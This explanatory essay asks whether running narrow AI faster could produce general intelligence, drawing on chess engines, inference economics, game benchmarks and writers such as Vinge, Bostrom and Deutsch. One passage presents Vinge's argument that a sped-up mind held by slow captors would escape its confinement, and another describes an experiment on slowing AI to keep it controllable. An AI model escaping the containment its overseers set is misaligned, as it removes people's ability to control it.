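# Could Running Narrow AI Faster Produce Artificial General Intelligence?

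## What "narrow", "general" and "faster" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that can do one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, including ones nobody built it for. For decades, nearly all AI was narrow, even as computers became faster by many orders of magnitude. This raises the question of whether speed alone could make a narrow system general.

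Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop, is stronger than any human even on old hardware. On the best machines it searches more than 500 million positions a second, by the Stockfish team's figures for version 18. Anyone can test the effect of a thousandfold increase in speed, because Chessify's *Stockfish 18 available for online analysis* lists the engine at about one million positions a second for free and about one billion for a fee. The extra speed improves the chess analysis and adds no other ability. The engine still has no way to take in a question about contract law. It cannot handle every chessboard either. The Stockfish team announced in 2026 that version 19 prints an error and shuts down when a user enters an invalid position, and it would do the same on a faster computer.

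For this engine, the answer is no. The wider question is harder, probably in part because extra speed can improve a program's results. At a thousand times the speed, the engine can make the same move in a thousandth of the time, or use the same time to examine a thousand times as many positions and perhaps find a better move. The processes that produce programs, such as training and research, can also be sped up, and the example of a chess engine on a rented server leaves them out.

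### Narrow and general

Researchers often place AI systems on two scales: generality, meaning how many different tasks a system can do, and capability, meaning how well it does each of them. The writer Benjamin Todd uses these scales in *Do we already have AGI?*, taking them from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow but strong, while GPT-2, an early language model, was perhaps general but weak. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

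Generality comes in degrees, so the point where AGI begins is a convention. According to Todd, the researcher Ben Goertzel brought the term into use around 2007 to contrast with narrow AI. Most definitions since then have put the line at the human level, but they differ over which humans and which tasks. The DeepMind paper compares a system with the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, requires a system to do nearly all the cognitive things humans do, and OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work.

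*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence more abstractly, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is based on features common to ten that psychologists had given. An environment is anything the agent can act on and get feedback from, such as a chess game or a law office. Stockfish plays chess superbly but cannot operate in a law office.

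Legg and Hutter saw that speed is hard to fit into this definition. An agent that solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, while one that takes an enormous time may only have tried one possibility after another, which takes hardly any intelligence. They settled on the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and makes speed of adaptation to new tasks the measure. It rejects most definitions of AGI, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general either. Speed of adaptation is different from processor speed. A faster processor can shorten the time an adaptable system needs to learn a new task, but it does not reduce the number of examples the system needs, and it does not give a program that cannot learn new tasks the ability to do so.

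*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the cognition of a well-educated adult into ten abilities worth ten points each. One of the ten is speed at simple tasks, such as reading, reacting and quick arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, but both got 3 for speed. All thirty points of progress therefore came from the other nine abilities, and full marks for speed would have raised GPT-5 only to 64. These figures are rough, because the equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and several of the speed tests also require sight or hearing. Even so, GPT-5 was a good deal broader than GPT-4 without scoring any higher for speed.

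### Five things that can go faster

People who ask whether a faster AI would be a more general one may have any of these in mind:

- A fixed program runs faster. An engineer moves a calculator's circuit to a chip a thousand times as quick, and 7 × 8 still comes to 56.
- A mind that keeps learning runs faster. A person who lived through a thousand years of thought in one calendar year could study law, then medicine, then physics.
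- A program searches more for each question. A chess engine looks at a thousand times as many positions before it moves.
- A system learns, or a population evolves, faster. A Go program plays a century's worth of practice games against itself in a week and changes its own settings after each batch.
- AI research goes faster. Engineers use quick, narrow tools to design chips and write code, and so get through ten years of experiments in two.

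The answer depends on which kind of "faster" is meant. Running a fixed program faster gives it no new abilities, almost by definition. For a mind that can learn, the dispute is over whether extra time helps only if it already understands enough. Search can in principle solve a surprisingly wide range of problems if something can check the answers, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Faster learning can produce new abilities, though which ones depends heavily on what the system learns from. Faster research could lead to AGI even if none of the tools involved became general.

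The first item on the list is a pure speedup, which runs the same computation in less time and still gives the same output for every input. Companies sell this kind of speedup. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a premium option for some of its Claude models, delivers output up to 2.5 times as fast from the same model, and the company states that intelligence and capabilities do not change. Anthropic also offers it for Claude Fable 5.2. A customer can use the saved time to make more attempts at a problem, but that is more search, and any improvement comes from the extra attempts.

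More search helps only some programs. An anytime algorithm is a program that has an answer ready whenever the user stops it and improves that answer the longer it runs. Stockfish works this way, but a calculator does not, because it stops once it has finished the sum.

Even an anytime algorithm can stop benefiting from extra time. In a debate on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Ege Erdil argued that chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997, which were weaker than the best humans at normal speeds, could have matched them with orders of magnitude more time per move. A critic replied that those machines had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory, and that in correspondence chess, where both sides have days to think, the extra time had helped the humans more. The point about correspondence chess doesn't answer Erdil, because his claim did not require giving the humans extra time too. The memory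 objection is fair, because extra time does little for a search that has no room to store its results.

### One fast thinker or many copies

A computer can do more per second by running one chain of dependent steps faster, which is called serial speed, or by running many chains side by side. A thousand copies of a program can answer a thousand separate questions in the time one copy takes to answer one, but they cannot finish a single argument any sooner if every line depends on the line before. Engineers make a related distinction between latency, the wait for a given piece of output, and throughput, the total output per second across all users.

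A language model's total throughput can be far higher than the speed each user gets. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it normally produces them one at a time because each depends on all the earlier ones. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates that, in one efficient arrangement, seven Nvidia H100 chips can serve Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to 136 users at once at 107 tokens a second each, or about 14,500 tokens a second in total. By the same calculation, the model's maximum speed for a single user is only 189 tokens a second, which takes 24 chips, and adding more chips makes it slower.

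The reason is a trade-off between sharing the work and coordinating it. In simplified form, the time for one token on N chips is

T(N) = a(√N − 1) + c/N

where c is the time a single chip would need to read the whole model from memory, and a reflects the delay when chips exchange partial results. The second term shrinks as N grows and the first one rises, so the total has a minimum, at N = (2c/a)^(2/3). Near that minimum, doubling the speed of the memory cuts the time per token by only about a fifth. A thousandfold rise in throughput is mostly a matter of buying more chips, whereas a thousandfold rise in serial speed would take different hardware or a different kind of model.

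Software can also make a model faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The rule for keeping or rejecting each token gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. Erdil estimates that this can halve the time per token. This is another pure speedup, but of a program whose output is partly random.

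### Why clock speed misleads

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) argues that a chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a single tick accomplishes very little. He is responding to a common argument that machines must think some ten million times faster than people, since synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second and the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than six thousand ticks. One that makes good use of the chip takes around 100 microseconds. A typical language model needs some 200 of these in sequence for every token, so it produces about 50 tokens a second, which is not far from the pace at which people read. His later calculation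 allows between 106 and 215 tokens a second for the five models he examined, which is still far from ten million times human speed.

Some of the comments under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* make valid points. Clock speed is the right measure for one fixed circuit, since slowing the clock a thousandfold slows the circuit a thousandfold. One engineer argued that a chip with a dedicated unit for every connection in a network could run it about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil answered that hardware on that scale might be a kilometre across, and that the speed of light would then limit the clock to roughly 300,000 ticks a second, though the engineer thought that many smaller chips with optical links would avoid this limit. The argument is about machines that someone might build, so it doesn't justify the comparison between today's chips and synapses.

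A deeper problem is that an AI's speed relative to a human depends on the task. Erdil estimated that machines are roughly 20 times as fast as humans at writing text and at least ten billion times as fast at multiplying 32-bit numbers. He remarked that by the logic that makes GPT-4 a faster thinker than a person, a calculator is a faster thinker than GPT-4. A calculator is faster at arithmetic, but it can't summarise a letter at all, so there is no speed to compare on that task. One commenter proposed comparing two systems only on tasks that both can do, preferably the hardest of those, which seems the most sensible way to use the word "faster".

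Erdil also observed that serial speed tends to fall as developers make systems more general and give them harder tasks. By his rule of thumb, a conventional language model with four times as many parameters runs at about half the speed. To that extent, systems have become slower as they became more general, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if speed were what narrow systems lacked.

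### Where things stand in December 2026

The leading AI systems are now large language models, which, unlike chess engines, are not narrow. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can write code for three-dimensional designs, lay out circuit boards and help with legal drafting, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also reports its results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions. It scored 62.7% through the test's standard interface and 99.9% through one that preserves its reasoning between requests.

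Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded to the release by declaring that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Earlier in the year, Todd had said that the models of that time were not AGI because they still did worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks. They disagree about what counts as AGI, but none of them doubts that these systems are far broader than a chess engine.

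Part of the question is now how these models became broad when they learned largely by predicting the next word of a text, which looks like a narrow task, and how much faster computing contributed. The other part is what more speed would add to a system that is already broad. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but does them faster, and that he gets more done with it. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the model's score of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Few people could match that score. But Goertzel's description fits a real possibility, an AI that is no more intelligent than a person but thinks many times faster. The essayist Gwern, in *llms can be faster*, distinguishes this from superhuman cleverness.

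## Why a faster copy of the same program has the same abilities

An AI that thought like a person, only faster, would be general from the start. A chess engine is not, and there is a short argument that no pure speedup could make it so:

1. A fixed narrow program is a map from inputs to outputs, with one output for each possible input.
2. A pure speedup leaves this map unchanged.
3. How general a program is depends only on which tasks its map covers.

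A pure speedup therefore adds no generality.

We can treat a program as an enormous table that lists an output for each input. A calculator's table lists 56 for 7 × 8 but has no row for a question about a lease. A faster chip finds the entry sooner, but it doesn't add any rows. If a program takes time t(x) to produce the output f(x) for the input x, a chip k times as fast produces the same f(x) in time t(x)/k. We can define a task as a set of inputs and the acceptable outputs for each, so whether the program can do the task depends on f and not on k. When a program makes random choices, each row lists the probabilities of the possible outputs, and a faster chip doesn't change those either.

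A pure speedup, by definition, doesn't change a program's map from inputs to outputs. Anyone who denies that the faster copy has the same abilities must therefore deny either that the program is a fixed map or that the map determines how general the program is. Each of these assumptions fails in some real cases, but none of those cases shows that the chess engine would become more general by running faster.

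### Is the faster copy more intelligent?

The argument is about generality, and it leaves open whether a faster copy might still count as more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumed that it would not. He was examining the claim that machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still. For that purpose he took intelligence and speed to be conceptually independent, so that more speed with no other relevant change does not count as more intelligence. He stipulated this without argument, but its purpose is fairly clear, because otherwise someone with a machine as intelligent as the most intelligent human could produce "greater than human" intelligence by buying a faster chip.

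The stipulation fits a little awkwardly with another in the same paper, that intelligence depends only on behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. The timing of an output is arguably part of behaviour too. In timed chess, for example, an opponent can tell a fast player from a slow one. Both stipulations can hold only if behaviour excludes timing.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked whether the faster of two agents that respond identically to every input is more intelligent, but he did not answer the question. He had argued that faster hardware does not necessarily bring more intelligence, and he noticed that the same reasoning should apply to software that computes the same function in fewer steps. If so, much clever programming makes programs faster but not more intelligent. Hutter also described a world that consists only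 of tic-tac-toe, where no player, however fast its computer, can behave more intelligently than one that follows the optimal strategy.

Answering the question of generality doesn't require solving Hutter's puzzle. Two agents that produce the same output for every input can do the same tasks, provided the tasks have no time limit.

### Programs that use the extra time

An anytime algorithm is harder than a calculator to describe as a fixed map from inputs to outputs. Given one second to search, Stockfish may choose a different move on a faster machine, so the same position no longer has a single output. Hutter cited such algorithms as one reason it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

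Counting computing steps as a second input repairs the argument. The program is then a function f(x, n), where x is the position and n is the number of steps. A machine that runs r steps a second for T seconds computes f(x, rT). Only the product of speed and time matters, so a machine that is a thousand times faster finds in one second the move that the slower one finds in about 17 minutes, provided that both have the same memory. Extra speed lets the machine reach a larger n in the same time, but the program already determines the answer for every n, and for Stockfish every answer is a chess move.

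A program that tries out moves will return a move, but one that tries out other programs could in principle return almost anything. Hutter thought that anytime algorithms can reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined settings if they have unlimited computation, but that they level off below it in more realistic settings, which usually involve learning. He named one exception, AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need infinite computing power.

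Systems that learn are a more serious exception. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes a "skill program", which is a frozen procedure for doing a task, from the system that generates skill programs and updates itself from feedback. In his example, the system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the network it produces after training on one game. The fixed-map argument applies to the finished network, but the training algorithm may respond to the same position differently on Monday and on Friday because it has learned something in between.

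Even a program that learns is a fixed function from its whole history of inputs to its outputs. If it receives the same situations and feedback in the same order, it goes through the same internal states and acquires the same skills, only sooner. Running it faster makes it more capable only if it also gets more experience. A program that practises against itself generates its own experience, so it can use nearly any amount of speed, but one that learns medicine from patients has to wait for new patients however fast it runs.

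### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

Hutter worked through what happens when an agent interacts with an environment and someone speeds up one or both of them.

If a program and its environment speed up at the same rate, their interaction stays the same but takes less time on an outside clock. Hutter pointed out that simulated people in a virtual world could not notice their computer becoming faster, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. If they had a window onto the real world, they would see it slow down. Outside observers could see a large difference, since such a society might produce many more inventions per calendar year.

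Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. The agent receives more information for each action it takes, so it can make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power left to process that information. Hutter compared this to getting more done by speeding up very slow colleagues. He thought there should be a limit to how much information an agent with limited computing power can use, or even search through.

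By a faster AI, most people mean the remaining case, where the agent speeds up and the world does not. Hutter expected this agent to make better decisions, since it has longer to think about each observation. But it also gets less new information for each hour of its own time, because observations arrive no faster than before. To a doctor who thought a thousand times as fast as her colleagues, a one-day wait for a blood test would feel like more than two and a half years. She could reread all her textbooks in that time and still not know the result.

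Hutter was unsure whether a fixed amount of information limits what an agent can do, and said this limit was much less clear than the one set by too little computing power. There is a firm limit in at least one kind of case. Thinking can work out what the observations imply, which may be a great deal, but if two diagnoses fit everything a doctor has seen equally well, she can't find out which is correct by thinking longer and needs a test that distinguishes them.

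### When a late answer is a wrong answer

The claim that generality depends only on the map fails when tasks have deadlines. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes three days to compute, even if it is accurate. To do a task with deadline d, a program must produce an acceptable output f(x) in a time t(x) no longer than d. A pure speedup divides t(x) by k, so it can increase the number of these tasks the program can do and never reduces it.

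An infinitely fast copy of a program would meet every deadline, but it would still do only the tasks for which the original program's outputs were acceptable.

Computer games are convenient for measuring this because researchers can choose whether the game waits for the player. Lester Leong used one in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, a 2024 experiment on whether slowing an AI down could make it easier to control. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI language model, played a text version of StarCraft II, a strategy game of building bases and armies. Its opponent was the game's own rule-based player at the easiest level. Leong added a delay to each of the model's responses and changed nothing else about it.

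The model took about 6.2 seconds to respond on average. It won all ten games with no added delay and all ten with its response time doubled. It won nine with 12.3 seconds of added delay, seven with 18.5, two with 24.6, and none with 30.8. It could tolerate the first few seconds of delay because it sent its orders in batches, and the game carried out each batch one order at a time while the model prepared the next. Leong also found that the model won no real-time games against a harder built-in opponent, which it had beaten about half the time when the game paused for it.

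Ten games per setting is a small sample, but a fall from ten wins to none is unlikely to be chance. A commenter on LessWrong raised a better objection. The model had never trained for slow play, and a player who knew it was slow would rely on automatic defences and long-term planning. Part of the measured decline therefore comes from using the wrong strategy for the speed, so the result exaggerates how much worse a slow agent must play. Leong replied that future models might work this out by reasoning.

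Leong also wrote that the delayed model kept making correct decisions and lost only because it was slow, but the log of one losing game makes this doubtful. The model had over 12,000 unspent minerals and an army consisting only of workers, and four of its next ten orders were for more workers. The delay itself may have caused some of this, but the decisions were not clearly good.

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in a shooting game with a five-minute limit. They added delays to Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model that normally responds in about a fifth of a second. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33 with no added delay, 0.29 with a quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. When the game waited for every answer, which amounts to unlimited speed, the score was 0.37. Removing the three-second added delay raised the score by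 0.21, while removing the remaining delay raised it by 0.04, about the size of the measurement error.

The same game shows how much the ceiling differs from one system to another. In a level where a single player collects coins under fire, Wang and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Player | Typical response time | Game waits | Game moves every 250 ms | Game moves every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
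| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.1 s | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based bot | almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Unlimited speed would help Gemini-3.1 Pro a great deal, because it can play the game well but is too slow for it. It would do little for Gemma-4 E4B, a small model that responds about fifty times as fast but plays badly even when the game pauses while it responds. The researchers' bot, a short set of hand-coded rules, beats every model in real time. A faster computer would not improve its play, and it loses heavily to Gemini when the game pauses while Gemini responds.

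Training helped the small model more than extra time could. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-4 E4B on this level for 30,000 steps, which changed how it mapped inputs to outputs but left its response time almost unchanged. Afterwards it scored 0.14 with the game moving every 250 milliseconds, more than twice the untrained model's score with all the time it needed.

Results from other games are mixed, which fits this picture. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that language models with response times only 20% shorter consistently beat slower ones, probably because the game has little strategic depth and a small model's moves are good enough if they come in time. StarCraft requires more strategy. When *Orak* (2025) stopped pausing that game, only one of the three models that had scored perfectly at the easy level still did so. That was GPT-4o, which took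 27 seconds per step, while GPT-4o mini took 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99. At the hard level, all three scored zero. *OmniGameArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won most often in a real-time contest although it was by far the slowest model there, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both sides in a match had the same delay.

Newer models face the same trade-off. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test built on the team battle game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 25.0% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 16.7% at high effort. At low effort it answered in 7.5 seconds on average instead of 16.7, so it could respond about 44 times per attempt instead of 27. This is not a pure speedup, since the model also thought less before each action, but the quicker answers apparently more than made up for that. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash was fast enough, but most of its actions achieved too little.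 It used up its allowance of 100 responses in 26 tasks at low effort and 29 at medium effort, and ran out of time in only one task at low effort and two at medium.

All these language models were broad systems before the experiments, and more speed let them do under a deadline what they could already do without one. None of the experiments shows that speed enabled a system to do a kind of task it could not do without a time limit.

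Speed alone could produce AGI if a program's only shortcoming were missing deadlines. An exact simulation of a human brain that ran a million times too slowly would take almost two years to do one minute of thinking, so it would fail at nearly every job. A computer a million times as fast would make it as useful as a person. But this simulation was never narrow in the sense that a chess engine is, because it already mapped inputs to the right answers.

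### Definitions that count speed or efficiency

Contrary to Chalmers's stipulation, some definitions make speed, or efficiency more broadly, part of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, described intelligence in 2008 as optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is roughly an agent's ability to steer the world towards outcomes it prefers. By this definition, if two agents achieve the same result, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. If the resource is time, a thousandfold speedup multiplies an agent's intelligence by a thousand.

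On this definition, the faster of Hutter's two agents is more intelligent but no more general. Later writers who adopted the definition added that the optimization must work across many domains. A chess engine can achieve nothing in a law office, so its ratio there is zero however fast it runs. If the ratios for all domains were added up, a fast enough calculator could outscore a person on arithmetic alone. A sensible version of the definition therefore has to look at each domain separately, so that speed in one cannot make up for having no ability in another.

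Efficiency means something else in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes the expected value of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Chollet then averages over the tasks, weighting each by how much it matters.

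This formula does not include time. A learner that masters a game after a thousand rounds gets the same score whether the rounds take an hour or a year. Chollet listed time, computation, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, for instance as a penalty, but he chose information because he thought it was the most useful guide for research at that point. A time penalty would favour the quicker of two systems that learn equally well, but it would not help a system that cannot learn the task, because the skill term would still be too low. A finished chess engine does not qualify for a score, since in Chollet's terms it is the product of an intelligent process.

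Of these definitions, only the one by Hendrycks and colleagues gives speed a fixed share of the score, ten points out of 100. A system needs some of those points to score above 90, but perfect speed alone would earn only ten. Most narrow programs could not earn all ten, because the points come from ten separate tests worth one point each, and a system has to be able to do a task before anyone can time it. The tests include reading a passage with full comprehension, picking the angriest of several voices and drawing circles with a mouse. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

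Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total score. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and say that a system that scored 90 points but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. A pocket calculator would presumably earn the speed point for arithmetic, and a calculator a million times as fast would earn the same point.

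## Sped-up dogs and people: whether speed helps only above a threshold

A dog is a better test of speed than a calculator because a dog learns, for example which doors open and which people feed it, and so could make some use of extra time. If the dog still couldn't follow a simple argument after a thousand years of learning, speed would seem to help only minds that are already good enough. Several writers believe in such a threshold, with animals below it and people above it or close to it. Others think that minds differ by degrees, in which case there may be no particular level of ability at which speed starts to matter.

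### A thousand years as a dog

The dog comes from *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a passage about keeping machines under control. Vinge argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out within some years of their own time. At that ratio, a prisoner's year of thought takes about half a minute of the captors' time.

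Vinge called a sped-up mind of human quality "weak superhumanity". He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times normal speed, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of its own time. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. He admitted it is hard to say what it would be like, but he suggested how much it would differ from the weak kind by asking about a sped-up dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At the same speed, those thousand years would pass in less than nine hours.

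Vinge evidently thought the answer was no, but he gave no argument for it. The intuition is plausible but hard to test, since real dogs live only about a dozen years and most of what they learn is lost when they die. Later in the essay, Vinge wrote that a mind whose capacity stays the same would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If so, speed eventually stops helping a human mind too, and a dog's mind differs only in reaching that point sooner.

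The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *FAQ*, a draft on superintelligence for a mailing list, where he wrote that no speedup could turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one (Bostrom, 1998). He added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. Allsop (1998) objected that evolution is less intelligent than a dog and had still produced dogs and people, given enough time. Less than a year before writing the draft, Bostrom himself had explained how sped-up poodles could be used to produce works of genius.

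### Genius from twenty poodles

Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if someone simply ran it fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. His answer depends on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, if it has enough tape and time. The argument goes roughly like this:

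1. A person of normal intelligence can follow the rules of a universal Turing machine, with enough scrap paper, time and patience.
2. By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical process can. Bostrom assumed that this includes whatever a brain does, and so rejected the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that it does not.
3. Whatever a finite superintelligence does is therefore something a Turing machine can compute.
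4. A person who worked fast enough could do the same by following the right program.

Nothing in this requires the worker to be as clever as a person. Bostrom gave a recipe for dogs:

1. Take twenty poodles.
2. Spend a few months teaching them the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give the input, and a dog answers by pushing with a paw.
3. Copy the dogs' brains into a simulation on a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer of planetary size.
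4. Show the tape to each simulated dog by stimulating its optic nerve, and read its answer from its motor nerves.
5. Write the program's instructions along one side of the tape, so that the dogs don't have to remember them.
6. Count whatever most of the dogs answer as the output, and give any dog that disagrees a simulated electric shock.
7. Have this machine run a "universal intelligence algorithm", or else a simulation of a human genius's brain.

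The dogs vote because they get bored and make mistakes, but probably not all at the same moment. Suppose each dog gets 5% of the steps wrong, independently. Then at least half of the twenty will be wrong on the same step about once in 90 million steps. Simulating a brain takes far more steps than that, so the recipe might need more dogs, but the vote's error rate falls very quickly as dogs are added.

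The dogs would have to be extremely fast. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall estimated in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that mature software might run the equivalent of a human mind on 10 to 100 trillion operations a second. If each push of a paw performed one operation, and the dogs made one push per second, even the lower figure would mean more than 300,000 years of work for one second of thought. With enough speed, the dogs would finish the computation and produce the work of a genius.

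### The program is the hard part

The replies came within a day or two. Sandberg (1997) distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. More speed increases only quantitative intelligence. He wrote that an uploaded dog remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. The poodles in the recipe are no more intelligent than the neurons in a person's head, because the intelligence is at a higher level of the system.

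Yudkowsky (1997) argued that a program is intelligent or not regardless of whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out its steps. He accused Bostrom of making the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment, Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. He concluded that no understanding takes place, since the man doesn't understand Chinese. The usual reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system.

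Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and he called his own message "rather silly". It is more useful than he allowed, because it separates two ways of speeding up a dog. As Sandberg said, a dog that thinks its own thoughts faster is still a dog. But if the dog carries out someone else's program, it is acting as a processor, and with enough speed it can produce whatever the program can. The computer that runs Stockfish is like the trained poodles. Within the limits of its memory, it could run any program, including an AGI if anyone had written one, but making it faster would not change which program it runs.

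The programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that by assuming a superintelligent program, Bostrom had in effect assumed that superintelligence already existed, since anyone who had the program could run it far better on a computer than on a pack of dogs. Finney thought the recipe avoided the interesting question of how hard it would be to create the program.

Bostrom hypothesized that someone of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming could learn to program a superintelligence in less than a week, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. He reasoned that a universal learning method might be short enough to write on the back of an envelope, and that a smart person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon. If nobody had done so, he thought, it was because the method would be too inefficient to be useful in practice. Universal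 search, which runs all possible programs until one produces an answer that passes a check, fits this description fairly well.

A year earlier, Finney had asked the list a similar question about an infinitely fast computer with infinite memory. The few people who answered thought that programming it to be intelligent would take perhaps only days. Finney was more sceptical, because he could not work out what the first program should be. A programmer could let a population of small programs compete and evolve, but the result would probably be a mess that took years to understand. It might contain intelligent beings that the programmer had no way to recognise.

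With unlimited speed, running a program takes no time, but someone still has to know which program to run and how to tell whether it worked. Bostrom may be right that a short program would be enough, but the person in his hypothesis gets a week of teaching from someone who already knows the answer.

### Is quality only a large amount of speed?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three kinds of superintelligence instead of two, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, but it need not be better at the things people can do. *Quality superintelligence*,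 a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo based on the book, defines this third kind as at least as fast as a typical human mind.

The three kinds differ in "direct reach" because they suit different tasks. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would. The three kinds have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually lead to the other two. For example, a fast enough human mind could spend a subjective century designing a cleverer mind.

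This equivalence does not extend to dogs. To eventually do everything a quality superintelligence can do, a fast human mind must already be able to do research and design minds. A fast dog can do neither, so its indirect reach would presumably stay close to what a dog can do directly. The claim that speed and quality eventually lead to the same abilities therefore assumes that the mind is above some threshold.

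Members of the reading group asked whether quality was separate from speed. The book acknowledges in a note that people can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, though very slowly. In that sense, a person with enough paper can already do everything a quality superintelligence can, only much more slowly. Vinge had also described the human advantage over animals as one of speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection does, whereas people try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.

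One member answered that improvements in speed and quality look different as they happen. Steadily increasing a system's speed steadily shortens the time it needs for each task, while steadily improving its quality may cause the time for certain tasks to drop suddenly.

Sorting a list is a simple case. A crude method compares every item with every other and takes about n² steps for n items, while a better one takes about n log n. The better method is roughly three times as fast for ten items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. No fixed speedup would let the crude method match it on lists of every length. Speed helps even less with a method that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices. That method takes 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more choices in the same time.

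We can therefore call quality a kind of speed, but the speedup needed to match it depends on the problem and is often far beyond what a computer could supply. Speed also doesn't give a system the ability to find the right procedure, even if the system can carry out any procedure. Another member of the group imagined giving a monkey an absurdly powerful universal computer. The monkey would have a fairly good idea of what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but no idea how to use the computer to get it.

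### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, thinks that people can find the right procedure as well as carry it out. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do what any other computer does. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology can make brains and AGIs equal in both.

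This is an argument about hardware. For the software, Deutsch relies on the claim that every thinking being must create explanations in fundamentally the same way people do, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replied that any special brain part needed for such thoughts could only be more computing hardware, and that an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

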